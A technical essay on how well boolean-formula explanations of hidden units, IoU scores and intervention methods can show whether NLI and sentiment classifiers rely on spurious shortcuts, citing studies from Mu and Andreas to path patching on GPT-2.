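Even when a cue is on the list and its unit has a formula, the formula may contain a different word that tends to occur in the same sentences. This may have happened with the swimming examples for unit 70, where the formula has "in" instead of "swimming". Unit 98 is also strongly active on one of these pairs, but its formula includes "swimming", so the two formulas give different impressions of that pair.

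Unit 362, whose formula looks for "outdoors", "outside", "near", "there" or "not", is a more telling case. Its three strongest examples are about something else:

- "there are at least two people in the picture"
- "more than one person is touching a liquid"
- "there are several people in this photo, and they are all making music"

All three hypotheses give a vague number, which is one way crowd workers wrote entailed sentences. The formula covers the first and third only because they contain "there". The second contains none of the five words, yet the unit's activation is 35.0, almost as high as for the first. "There" may have been chosen because it is common in such sentences, while "least", "several" and "more than one" each cover only a few. If "there" already covers eight of the ten pairs with "least", adding "least" can add at most two more pairs.

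Something similar may have happened with unit 0, whose formula mainly requires low overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Its three strongest examples include a hypothesis about a naked woman and one about cats. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) lists "naked" and "cats" among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI, where 88% and 89% of their occurrences, respectively, are in hypotheses with that label. Neither word is in the formula. The unit may respond to these words in particular or to most contradictions. The formula fits both explanations, because contradictions tend to have little overlap with the premise.

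Which word takes the place of a cue depends on which words occur together in the probing set, so a different set of sentences could lead to a different formula. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this is a serious problem. The researchers fed BERT about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. For each of 25 randomly chosen hidden units in the final layer, they collected the ten sentences that activated it most strongly. Two annotators then looked for a common pattern in these groups and in groups of ten random sentences, without knowing which was which. Both found a pattern for 80% of the units, but for only 14% of the random groups.

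Most units looked easy to interpret when the text came from a single source, but the interpretation changed with the source. The Quora sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia passages were about events on a particular date, and the top sentences from novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four sources.

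A formula search should be less vulnerable to this illusion because it considers all sentences instead of the top ten. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that used all sentences. They sorted the sentences from each source by a unit's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single source, it did for 23% to 30% of unit-word combinations. This would happen by chance in only 1.7% of cases, so most of these trends are probably real. But only 1.9% of the combinations showed a steady trend in all four sources.

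Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the datasets. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's activations. The sentences that activate a unit most strongly in one dataset can therefore have little in common with those that activate it most strongly in another.

The version of BERT in this study had not been trained for any particular task. Hidden units near the output of a trained NLI classifier may behave more consistently, because training ties them to the labels. Still, Mu and Andreas's formulas come only from image captions. To support a claim that a classifier does not use a shortcut on other text, one would at least want to repeat the search on MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from several genres.

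### When the cue is known in advance

A researcher who knows which cue to look for can fix much of this. They can add the cue to the feature list, write enough sentences that contain it, and include every unit that fires on those sentences. They can also write sentences in which the cue appears without the words that usually accompany it, so that another word doesn't take its place.

Adding sentences to the probing set can have a large effect. Suppose a unit fires on 60% of the pairs that contain the cue and on 5% of all other pairs. If the probing set has 10,000 pairs and 20 of them contain the cue, the unit fires on 12 of these and on 499 others. A formula with only the cue in it then has an IoU of 12/519, or about 0.02. If the researcher instead uses 1,000 pairs with the cue and 1,000 without it, the unit fires on 600 and 50 pairs, and the same formula has an IoU of 600/1,050, or about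 0.57. The unit behaves the same way in both cases, but only the second probing set reveals its response to the cue.

With such a probing set, the researcher could also compare how often each unit fires with and without the cue, using no formula. A formula may still help find the conditions under which a unit responds. The absence rules in GPT-2 suggest that these conditions matter, because a unit may respond to a cue in only some contexts. Sentences from a few templates could easily miss the right context. They are also a narrow dataset, so the lesson from BERT applies to them too.

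Targeted sentences can therefore support a claim about a named cue in contexts like the ones tested, but they cannot show that a classifier uses no shortcut at all. Checks of datasets have a similar limitation. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes NLI pairs made from questions and answers about films, and checks them for the patterns known from SNLI and MNLI. Negation no longer marked the pairs without entailment, and length was hardly related to the label. However, the words most associated with a label in the new data included "son", "years" and "police", which the SNLI patterns would not have suggested. Some word will always top such a ranking, so these associations may be too weak to matter.

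In other datasets, the unexpected cues are strong. When language models write NLI pairs, some words from the prompt become closely tied to one label. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, at least 80% of the hypotheses containing "There" in the data from GPT-4 are entailed, and at least 80% of those containing "The" in the data from Mistral, another language model, are contradictions. Few people would suspect "the", and a language model asked to propose further candidates may overlook it too, but a list of the most common words would include it. It therefore makes sense to keep the general word list and add the suspected cues to it.

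## How much of a unit's behaviour the formula leaves unexplained

A formula may match its unit poorly even if the word list contains every relevant cue and the probing set has plenty of sentences for each. The IoU measures how well the formula and unit match, but the score supports only limited conclusions.

### What follows from a score of 0.239

Unit 15's IoU of 0.239 means that the unit and the formula disagree on 76% of the sentence pairs where the unit fires or the formula is true. On those pairs, something outside the formula, possibly including a cue, determines whether the unit fires.

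If the unit fires where the formula is false, something else turned it on. If it stays off where the formula is true, something else kept it off, as "twitter" does in GPT-2. The IoU combines both errors in one number, so the same score can describe very different situations. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pairs:

| Formula | Firing pairs covered | Firing pairs missed | False alarms | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
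| Narrow | 239 | 761 | 0 | 239/1,000 = 0.239 |
| Medium | 500 | 500 | 1,092 | 500/2,092 = 0.239 |
| Broad | 1,000 | 0 | 3,184 | 1,000/4,184 = 0.239 |

With the narrow formula, an unlisted cue could be turning the unit on in 761 pairs. The broad formula leaves no such pairs, but a cue could be keeping the unit off in 3,184 others.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, recommend reporting several measures together, two of which separate the errors. Activation coverage is how often the formula is true when the unit fires, and detection accuracy is how often the unit fires when the formula is true. The narrow formula has 24% activation coverage and 100% detection accuracy, while the broad one has 100% activation coverage and 24% detection accuracy. Neither measure can be lower than the IoU, so both are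 at least 24% for unit 15, but Mu and Andreas do not report them.

Even a very high IoU would not rule out that a unit uses a rare cue, because the few pairs that contain a word such as "least" barely affect the score. An IoU of 1 would leave no misses, but the cue might always occur together with a word in the formula, and the match would be shown only for the probing set. The highest score among the units discussed so far is 0.586.

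### High scores from common features

That score is for unit 473. Most of it may be due to the unit firing often, since a formula that is nearly always true gets a score about equal to the unit's firing rate.

The paper does not give firing rates for individual units, but the IoU scores put a rough limit on them. Nearly every premise contains a noun, so the search can always find a noun formula whose IoU is close to the unit's firing rate. The best IoU it found was 0.586 for unit 473 and 0.239 for unit 15, so unit 473 cannot fire on much more than 59% of pairs, and unit 15 cannot fire on much more than 24%.

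With an estimate of the firing rate, we can compare a score with chance. If a unit fires on a share p of the pairs and an unrelated formula is true for a share q, the expected IoU is about

pq / (p + q − pq)

If unit 15 fires on 24% of pairs and its formula is true for 10%, chance would produce an IoU of about 0.08. The actual score is three times as high, so the formula explains some of the unit's behaviour. Unit 0's score may be barely above chance. Its formula requires a noun in the premise, an overlap of at most 50%, and the absence of two words and one verb tag, so the formula is probably true for most pairs. If it is true for 80% and the unit fires on 35%, chance would produce an IoU of 0.32, compared with the actual 0.355.

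Many units seem to have this problem. Mu and Andreas list the 17 units whose best one-feature formula is "pre:NN" and another 14 with "hyp:NN", which together make up about 40% of the roughly 77 units that pass the selection rule. For these units, no single word on the list has a higher IoU than the presence of a singular noun.

The effect of firing rates also complicates one of the paper's main findings. For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the classifier's accuracy on the inputs where the unit fires. In the image classifier, accuracy was higher for units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In the NLI classifier, accuracy was lower for units with a higher IoU (a correlation of −0.60 for three-feature formulas). Mu and Andreas take this negative correlation as a sign that units with simple descriptions reflect spurious correlations.

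But the accuracy figures come from SNLI, where a cue such as "nobody" usually points to the correct label. A unit that detects such a cue should therefore fire mainly on pairs the classifier gets right. Another possible explanation is that many units with a high IoU fire often. Their accuracy would tend towards the classifier's average, while units that fire less often could fire mainly on easy pairs. Comparing units with similar firing rates would help distinguish between these explanations.

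### What the threshold discards

The formula describes only whether a unit is on, but how strongly the unit fires also affects the output. The final layer multiplies the activation by a weight for each label, so a cue that doubles the activation also doubles the unit's contribution to every score. If the unit was already on, this doubling changes neither its on/off record nor the formula.

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for hypotheses that contain "sitting" but not "alone", 20 for those that contain both words, and zero for all others. The formula "hyp:sitting" then has an IoU of 1, even though "alone" can also change the prediction.

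Unit 16 may be a real example. Its formula is true if the premise contains a singular noun and the hypothesis contains none of "wearing", "sleeping", "sitting" and "eating" (IoU 0.387). The three hypotheses with the strongest activations, between 28 and 33, all add a purpose or an occasion:

- A woman raises her hand in a parade "for st. patrick's day".
- A skater "is trying to impress his girlfriend".
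- Three musicians "are trying to attract a crowd".

Crowd workers often wrote neutral hypotheses this way, and the classifier correctly labels all three as neutral. The formula lists words that tend to occur when the unit is off, but nothing in it indicates what the strongest examples have in common.

A higher threshold might reveal such a pattern, but it would leave out whatever the unit does at lower activations. Image studies usually have this problem, because their formulas cover only the highest 0.5% of activations. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered the threshold, some categories of concept became more common in the explanations and others less common, so they fit a separate formula to each range of activations.

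The lower activation ranges also seem to affect the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking them changed an image classifier's predictions about as much as masking the highest activations. However, the formulas for some of these ranges were nearly the same across units, often combining colors and backgrounds, as in "Sky OR Blue". The noun tags in the text formulas could have a similar cause. With a threshold of zero, weak activations count as much as strong ones, and a unit may have many weak activations with no specific pattern.

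### The best formula can still be a poor one

The beam search could cause some of the mismatch. The optimal search by La Rosa and Gilpin avoids this problem for image classifiers. For each unfinished formula, their algorithm estimates the highest IoU that any completion could reach, and it never underestimates this value.

Suppose an unfinished formula covers 240 of the 1,000 sentence pairs on which a unit fires, has no false alarms, and can take one more feature. If no feature on the list covers more than 100 of those pairs, the finished formula cannot score above 0.34. If the search has already found a formula that scores 0.35, it can discard this one without trying any additions. The algorithm always continues with the formula that has the highest estimate, and it stops when no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

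The hard part is to make the estimates tight enough to discard most formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin separate image positions with only one concept from positions where several concepts overlap. Where there is only one concept, the algorithm can calculate the effect of adding a feature with OR, AND or AND NOT from simple counts. Where concepts overlap, it has to use upper and lower limits.

In the hardest setting, with 1,198 concepts that often overlapped, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin expect it to be slower on Mu and Andreas's text data. A sentence pair almost always has many features, so the search would have to use the less precise limits.

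In 73% to 93% of the cases where beam search missed the best formula, depending on the classifier, the best formula had a different set of concepts and a higher score. But the gain was small. The average IoU of the affected units rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, one of three standard image classifiers in the comparison, and by less in the other two.

A perfect search would therefore explain hardly any more of these units' behaviour. At an IoU of 0.077, the unit and the formula differ on 92% of the positions where at least one is active. The small gains also show that formulas with different concepts can have almost the same score, so if the best formula leaves out a concept, that is only weak evidence that the unit does not respond to it.

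Some conditions in a formula may have no supporting evidence. For example, beam search returned the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such scene. The optimal search returned a formula that excludes dining rooms only for flowers and has the same IoU.

Unit 15's formula could have a similar flaw. Its condition AND NOT "pre:sits" applies to all four verbs, but the data may support it only for hypotheses about sitting. Checking this would require pairs whose premise contains "sits" and whose hypothesis is about sleeping or eating.

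### Is IoU the right score?

Many other scores would be worse. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 scores for explanations of a unit fall when the explanation becomes clearly worse. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the inputs that a good explanation applies to, as if "pet" covered only half of all pets. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the explanation applies to twice as many. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, for real units as well as for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

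Plain accuracy fails both tests because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these inputs dominate the result. Activation coverage, which the study calls recall, fails the extra-labels test because adding inputs to an explanation can never reduce it. Detection accuracy, or precision, fails the missing-labels test because removing inputs at random does not create false alarms. Both errors matter. For a unit that fires only for pets, the explanation "animal" has full coverage and "dog" has no false alarms, but the first is too broad and the second too narrow.

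Only five scores pass: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines coverage and false alarms across thresholds. On real units, IoU fell in 94% of cases in the missing-labels test and almost all cases in the extra-labels test.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests change a large share of the labels, but a claim that a classifier does not use a shortcut may depend on a handful of sentences.

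The tests also start from explanations that already fit. If a formula fits poorly and the unit fires often, random additions can raise the IoU. Suppose a unit fires on 5,000 of 10,000 pairs, and a formula is true for 1,000 pairs, of which 800 are firing pairs. Its IoU is 800/5,200, or 0.15. If we make the formula true for another 1,000 pairs at random, about 467 of them will be firing pairs, and the IoU rises to 1,267/5,733, or 0.22, even though the formula is less specific. Broad noun tags help the search reach higher scores for the same reason.

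Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on units with a known function, such as the final units of a classifier, each of which stands for one category. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88. IoU reached 0.81, barely above precision at 0.80, which had failed the missing-labels test. The researchers suspect that scores like IoU do worse because they treat each activation as either on or off.

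One could easily report the correlation between a text formula and the unit's activation alongside the IoU. In the example with "sitting" and "alone", the IoU is perfect but the correlation would be below 1, showing that the formula does not fully explain the unit's behaviour.

### New sentences and rival formulas

Mu and Andreas score their formulas on the same pairs they search on, so chance may have inflated the results. Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring explanations on data held out from the search.

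Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured score can be from its true value on new inputs. If the probing set is a random sample, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured IoU of every candidate explanation differs from its true value by at most

r = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2u) )

where N is the number of candidates and u is the number of inputs on which the unit fires or the explanation applies. A larger N increases the margin because more candidates can fit well by luck.

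Suppose u is 1,200 for unit 15, and we want 95% confidence. For a single formula chosen in advance, the margin is 0.04. But Mu and Andreas's search chooses from more than 8 × 10^19 formulas of length five, which raises the margin to 0.14. Unit 15's measured IoU is 0.239, so we can be confident only that the true value is above roughly 0.10. For formulas with thirty features, the margin would be about 0.34. The margin has to account for every formula the search could choose, not just the half a million that a beam search checks, because the data determines which ones it checks.

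This is a worst-case calculation. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, it does not account for how candidates are related, and many formulas differ by only one word, so the true inflation is probably much smaller. Scoring the finished formula on new pairs would settle the question with little extra work, because N would then be 1 and the margin would return to 0.04 for the same u. SNLI's test set, which has about as many pairs as the validation set, would be large enough.

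A good result on new pairs would show that the formula's fit is not just luck, but the formula could still be incomplete. If a unit responds to a cue that the formula omits, the IoU will be about equally low on the original pairs and the new ones.

Yan and colleagues also study whether a slightly different probing set would lead to another explanation. They draw 100 samples of the same size from the original set, in which an input can appear several times or not at all. They repeat the search on each sample and count how often it returns each explanation.

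One test ran the single-concept search of Network Dissection repeatedly on image classifiers. The search returned a unit's most frequent concept in 91% of runs on average in ViT-B/16, an image transformer, and in 79% in ResNet-50. In ConvNeXt-Base, the figure was only 28%, and about seven concepts per unit were needed to account for 90% of the runs. A search for five-feature formulas over words would probably be less stable, since replacing one rare word with another barely changes the IoU.

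To support a claim that a cue is not used, it would make sense to collect every formula that scores highest in at least one run or comes close to the highest score. The cue's absence from all of them is better evidence than its absence from the single best formula.

Yan and colleagues also collect the most frequent explanations until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, then calculate a guaranteed minimum probability that the right explanation is among them. The guarantee holds only if the right explanation is one of the candidates and its true score is higher than every other candidate's by some fixed gap.

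For formulas over words, the gap can be tiny. In the example with a rare cue, adding the cue raised the IoU by 0.02, from 0.24 to 0.26. To guarantee that a single search makes the right choice at that gap, the margin r must be at most 0.01. With 8 × 10^19 candidates and 95% confidence, this takes about 250,000 pairs on which the unit fires or the formula is true, while SNLI has 570,000 pairs in total.

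The guarantee also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although all the samples come from one probing set. If a cue is missing from that set, it is missing from every sample, so all 100 runs could produce the same formula even if the unit responds strongly to that cue.

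## From hidden units to the prediction

Even a formula that matches its hidden unit perfectly describes only when the unit fires. Whether the classifier relies on a cue also depends on what the final layer does with the unit's activation. In the classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, this last step is simple. The final layer has a weight for each combination of unit and label, and the score for a label is

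s(label) = b(label) + w₁(label) × a₁ + w₂(label) × a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄(label) × a₁₀₂₄

where a₁ to a₁₀₂₄ are the activations and b(label) is a constant. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. For example, the odds of contradiction against entailment are e raised to the power s(contradiction) − s(entailment). A unit's effect on these odds therefore depends on its activation and on the difference between its two weights.

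| Unit | Main content of the formula | Entailment weight | Neutral weight | Contradiction weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | hypothesis has "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 39 | hypothesis has "nobody" | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 133 | hypothesis has "inside", "home", "indoors", "eating" or a word close to "couch" | −0.125 | −0.024 | 0.088 |
| 99 | high word overlap | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
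| 473 | premise has a noun, and hypothesis lacks "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.050 |

The small weights can have a large effect on the prediction because the activations are large. For example, unit 15 has an activation of 30.7 when the hypothesis is "A woman sits in the lobby waiting on the doctor". This raises the contradiction score by 2.6 and lowers the entailment score by 2.5, which multiplies the odds of contradiction relative to entailment by about 180.

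The signs also match the cues in the training data. Units 15 and 39 push the prediction towards contradiction, and the overlap unit pushes it towards entailment. Unit 39 acts mostly by lowering the entailment score, so its contradiction weight alone would understate its effect.

### Sentences built from the formulas

Mu and Andreas used the formulas and weights to construct sentence pairs that the classifier gets wrong. They call these "copy-paste" adversarial examples, because they come from adding, removing or replacing a few ordinary words. The paper shows four for NLI:

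| Unit | Edit | Correct label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 133 | Hypothesis "5 women sit around a table" gains "near a couch" | entailment → neutral | entailment → contradiction |
| 15 | Premise about a woman with golf balls no longer mentions that she is reaching into a hole; hypothesis says she is sitting down | contradiction → neutral | stays contradiction |
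| 941 | Premise moves two sitting people from a station to a pool; hypothesis says they are inside and not standing | entailment → neutral | stays entailment |

The classifier's wrong answers on these examples are good evidence that it has a problem, and anyone can check them without looking at a hidden unit. The formulas did not need to be accurate to help find the examples. Unit 133's formula has an IoU of only 0.202, but it was still useful for choosing "couch" as a word to try.

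The edits are weaker tests of reliance because all four change the correct label. Even a classifier that interprets the sentences correctly should change its answer when "nobody but" is added, in that case to neutral. A better test would compare "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" with "Only the ladies are cooking". The two sentences mean the same thing and are both neutral, so a classifier that labels only the first a contradiction is relying on "nobody". For "couch", adding "near a lamp" instead could show whether any added detail has the same effect.

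The examples also don't show that the chosen unit caused the mistake. Unit 70, whose formula also includes "nobody", has a contradiction weight of 0.051 and may have contributed. Mu and Andreas did not set unit 39 to zero to see whether the prediction would recover, and they caution that their explanations cannot establish a causal chain from input to decision. Some of their image examples also worked on other networks. Coloring the water blue in a photo of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto" in several of them, so studying the unit had probably revealed a bias in the shared training data.

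This matters little for finding a shortcut, but it matters for showing that the classifier doesn't use one. If no formula leads to a successful edit, the classifier may still use a shortcut that the formulas missed.

The correlation of −0.60 between a unit's IoU and the classifier's accuracy also does not show that units with a low IoU are free of shortcuts, even if Mu and Andreas are right that units with simple formulas reflect them. IoU accounts for only 36% of the variation in accuracy between units, and a unit that responds to a cue missing from the word list would also have a low IoU. The correlation also does not take the output weights into account. It compares the classifier's accuracy on different sets of sentences, without testing the effect of changing any unit.

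### Cues that switch a unit off

A cue can also affect the prediction by keeping a unit inactive. Unit 473 has a negative weight for contradiction, so it makes contradiction less likely when it fires. Its formula contains "nobody" under NOT. If "nobody" keeps the unit from firing, contradiction becomes more likely.

Suppose unit 473 would have an activation of 10 without the word. The unit's contradiction weight is 0.070 lower than its entailment weight, so turning it off raises the contradiction score by 0.7 relative to the entailment score, which doubles the odds of contradiction against entailment. The strongest example for this unit has an activation of 31.6, and turning the unit off in that example would multiply the odds by about 9.

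The same cue can work in both ways at once. "Sleeping" turns unit 15 on, and it also appears under NOT in the formulas for units 16 and 473, which both have negative contradiction weights. If "sleeping" raises unit 15 from 0 to 10 and lowers the other two from 10 to 0, the odds of contradiction against entailment rise about 21-fold. Someone who looked only at unit 15 would expect a 5-fold increase.

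This is easy to miss when looking for a shortcut to contradiction, because the natural place to start is with units that fire for the cue and have a positive contradiction weight, and unit 473 meets neither condition. Setting a suspicious unit to zero, a common way to test what it does, also gives the wrong result here, because it has the same effect as adding "nobody". Removing the word's effect would require restoring the activation the unit would have had without the word.

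The formula is weak evidence that "nobody" turns off unit 473, because few pairs in the probing set contain the word and the unit might be inactive on them for another reason. But anyone claiming that the classifier does not use the shortcut would have to rule out the possibility that "nobody" affects the prediction by turning off this unit.

### Many small changes

Even if every unit has a formula with an IoU of 1 and none of the formulas contains the cue, the classifier can still rely on the cue.

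Imagine that adding the cue raises the activation of 200 units by 0.2 each, and that each of these units has a weight of 0.05 for contradiction and zero for the other labels. The contradiction score then rises by

200 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2.0

which multiplies the odds of contradiction by e², or about 7.4. If the probability of contradiction was 20% before, it is now 65%. But if all 200 units were already firing, none of them has switched on or off. Their on/off records are the same with and without the cue, so the formulas and IoU scores are the same too.

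The weight of 0.05 is typical of the units Mu and Andreas list. Having 200 units active at once is less realistic for their classifier. Most of its 1,024 units fire on fewer than 5% of pairs, so probably fewer than 100 are active on a typical pair. But 40 units that each change by 1 would have the same effect, and a change of 1 is still small for units whose activations can exceed 40. In BERT, hidden units are rarely exactly zero, so hundreds could easily change together.

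Longer formulas or a better search would not reveal such a cue, because in the example each formula already perfectly describes its unit's on/off record. Testing the units one at a time would not help much either, because undoing the change in one of the 200 units lowers the contradiction score by 0.01, which changes the odds by about 1%. A researcher could reasonably call each effect negligible and wrongly conclude that their total is negligible too.

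For a particular pair of inputs that differ only in the cue, it is possible to calculate exactly how much each unit contributes. The change in the log of the odds of contradiction against entailment is the sum, over all units, of

(contradiction weight − entailment weight) × (activation with the cue − activation without it)

One could then calculate how much of the total comes from units whose formulas mention the cue. A low share would mean the formulas miss most of the cue's effect. Mu and Andreas do not report such a breakdown, and it would cover only the pairs tested. A proof would have to bound the whole sum to cover every input.

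### Cues that the network represents but does not use

Conversely, units can respond to a word without affecting the prediction, as in the earlier case of a unit that adds the same amount to all three scores. Several units can also cancel each other out. Suppose two units both have an activation of 10 for "nobody" and are otherwise inactive. One has a contradiction weight of 0.05, the other −0.05, and all their other weights are zero. Both would have the perfect formula "hyp:nobody", but together they would not change any score.

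The same gap appears in trained networks. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examined NLI and fact-checking models trained not to rely on a known spurious cue. The models became more robust to the cue on test sets such as HANS, but probes could extract more information about it from their hidden layers than from those of ordinary models.

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports a similar result for BERT on SNLI and MNLI. The cues were word overlap, negation words, and hypotheses that are a subsequence of the premise. Every debiasing method it compared, except its own, made several of these cues easier to extract. Its own method targets the hidden features directly. A formula search might therefore find more units that respond to a cue in a classifier that relies less on that cue.

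Retraining the last layer separates what the hidden units encode from what the prediction uses even more clearly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) takes a network that has learned a shortcut, keeps its hidden layers, and retrains only the final layer on a small dataset in which the cue no longer predicts the label. This method matched or outperformed the best existing ones on standard tests of spurious correlations. It also reduced large image classifiers' reliance on backgrounds and textures.

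The hidden units in such a network have exactly the same activations before and after retraining, so a formula search would return the same formulas and IoU scores for both versions, although one relies on the cue much more than the other. The formulas alone therefore cannot show how much a classifier relies on a cue.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) explains the success of last-layer retraining in similar terms. The new weights reduce the influence of a part of the network that had learned the spurious feature. However, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that a network can discard information the task needs before the last layer. They improved results on several benchmarks by choosing features from all layers.

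For text, researchers often test this kind of method on MNLI with negation words as the cue. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the setup, which divides sentence pairs into six groups by their label (one of three) and whether they contain a negation word such as "nobody" or "never". The main measure is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. High accuracy on that group would be better evidence than a formula that the classifier does not use the shortcut, but only for those words and that dataset.

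A classifier can learn good features for its task and still rely on a shortcut, because its final weights may favor the spurious cue. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), which includes experiments with BERT on MNLI, concludes that ordinary training already produces good features for the real task, but warns practitioners not to infer that spurious correlations are unimportant.

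### From descriptions to interventions

The most direct way to check whether hidden units carry a cue to the output is to change their activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, combined such interventions with a test of how well explanations describe units. The explanations came from an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of 300,000 hidden units in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. A typical description is "color-related words". Like boolean formulas, these descriptions are claims about when a unit is active, but they are less precise.

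The first test, which Huang and colleagues call the observational mode, checks whether a unit is active for all inputs that fit its description and for no others. They picked 300 units at random from the roughly 1,700 that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. For each description, another language model produced 20 matching words or phrases and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the unit, to find inputs that the description had missed.

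The descriptions had an average precision of 64% and an average recall of 50%. A single unit with these values would have an IoU of about 0.39. GPT-4's own ratings did not help identify the better descriptions among the 300, since their correlation with the test results was −0.1.

This is partly because the ratings used only ten text excerpts per unit, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit is active only for "2000" and its description is "2000 and 2001". The number 2001 is so rare that the five random excerpts would probably not include it, so the description could get a perfect rating. Huang and colleagues deliberately included such cases.

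Some of the errors would be hard to guess from the description. One unit that GPT-4 had associated with small or minor changes was just as active for "drastic" and "enormous". A unit for days of the week also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and did not respond to some days when "on" was missing.

The second test, the intervention mode, checks whether the model uses the units. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on the same sentence with 2000 instead of 2023 and store the activation of a unit that supposedly represents years. They then run the 2023 sentence again but insert the stored activation into that unit. If the unit carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001.

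Because a concept may involve many units, Huang and colleagues replaced units in groups. For each concept, such as numbers, verbs or places, they ranked the units in a layer by GPT-4's ratings and replaced the top few percent, then larger shares, up to the entire layer. They did the same with random units and with the units whose activations correlated most with the relevant words. Each test used 256 pairs of sentences.

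On most tasks, the units selected using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. The only exception was numbers, where they had more effect than random units but still far less than the units chosen by correlation. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the highest correlation, still hundreds of units, accounted for about 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single unit changed the model's answer as expected, but replacing all units in the first layer had a strong effect.

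This last contrast is the most useful part of the study for an absence claim. A researcher who changed the units one by one and saw no change in the output could easily have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the information in that layer. The 200 units above illustrate the reason for this error.

The result does not carry over directly to Mu and Andreas's classifier. Its units feed straight into the output, and one with an activation of 30 can change a prediction on its own. Most units in GPT-2 XL are many layers away from the output, and later layers can combine or counteract their effects.

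GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old models, so we probably can't infer much about newer explanations from the specific numbers. The distinction between encoding and use is still relevant. Oikarinen and colleagues have since extended the observational work by comparing scores for how well an explanation describes a unit. Other researchers have moved away from single hidden units, as Friedman and colleagues did with their rules for attention features. Researchers have also intervened on attention heads to give a fairly detailed account of a shortcut in a text classifier.

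### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative after planting a shortcut in the training data. They inserted one actor's name only into positive reviews and another's only into negative ones. The training set had 24,862 reviews, each a two-sentence excerpt. In the main experiments, each name occurred in about 72 reviews, or 0.3% of the set.

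The test used about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions: with the original actor, the positive actor and the negative actor. Averaged over four classifiers with different pairs of actors, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the review contained the negative actor's name. On negative reviews, the positive actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When each name appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifiers got nearly all of these misleading cases wrong.

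With only 24 reviews per name, the effect depended on the classifier. The positive actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 percentage points in two of the four classifiers and by less than one point in the other two. The names were perfectly correlated with a label in the data for all four, so again, not all the classifiers relied on a correlation in their data.

To find out how the name reaches the prediction, Eshuijs and colleagues used a method called path patching. It has three steps:

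1. Run the classifier on a review with the planted name and record the difference between the scores for the two labels.
2. Replace the name with a neutral one of the same length, run the classifier again, and store the activations.
3. Run the original review once more, but insert the stored activation of a single component, and measure how much the score difference changes.

They applied this to 200 positive reviews with the negative actor's name. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effects on the prediction. The strongest was head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2), followed by 10.10 and 10.6. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to a random one, and its output favored the label associated with the planted name.

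The researchers then repeated the procedure to see which components affected these heads. The block of ordinary hidden units in the first layer mattered most, although later blocks also played a role. Apparently, the early units add information about the actor at the position of the name, and the late heads copy it to the position where the classifier makes its decision.

The blocks of hidden units in the later layers had little direct effect on the prediction. Someone who fitted formulas only to those units, which are the closest counterpart to the ones Mu and Andreas examined, would have missed most of what directly affected the prediction.

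Eshuijs and colleagues also tested how complete their account was. They gave the classifier reviews with a neutral name and inserted the activations that the negative actor's name would have caused, but only along the path from the first block of units through the three heads. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the gain on negative ones. The rest of the effect must come through other parts of the network or through interactions the test did not include.

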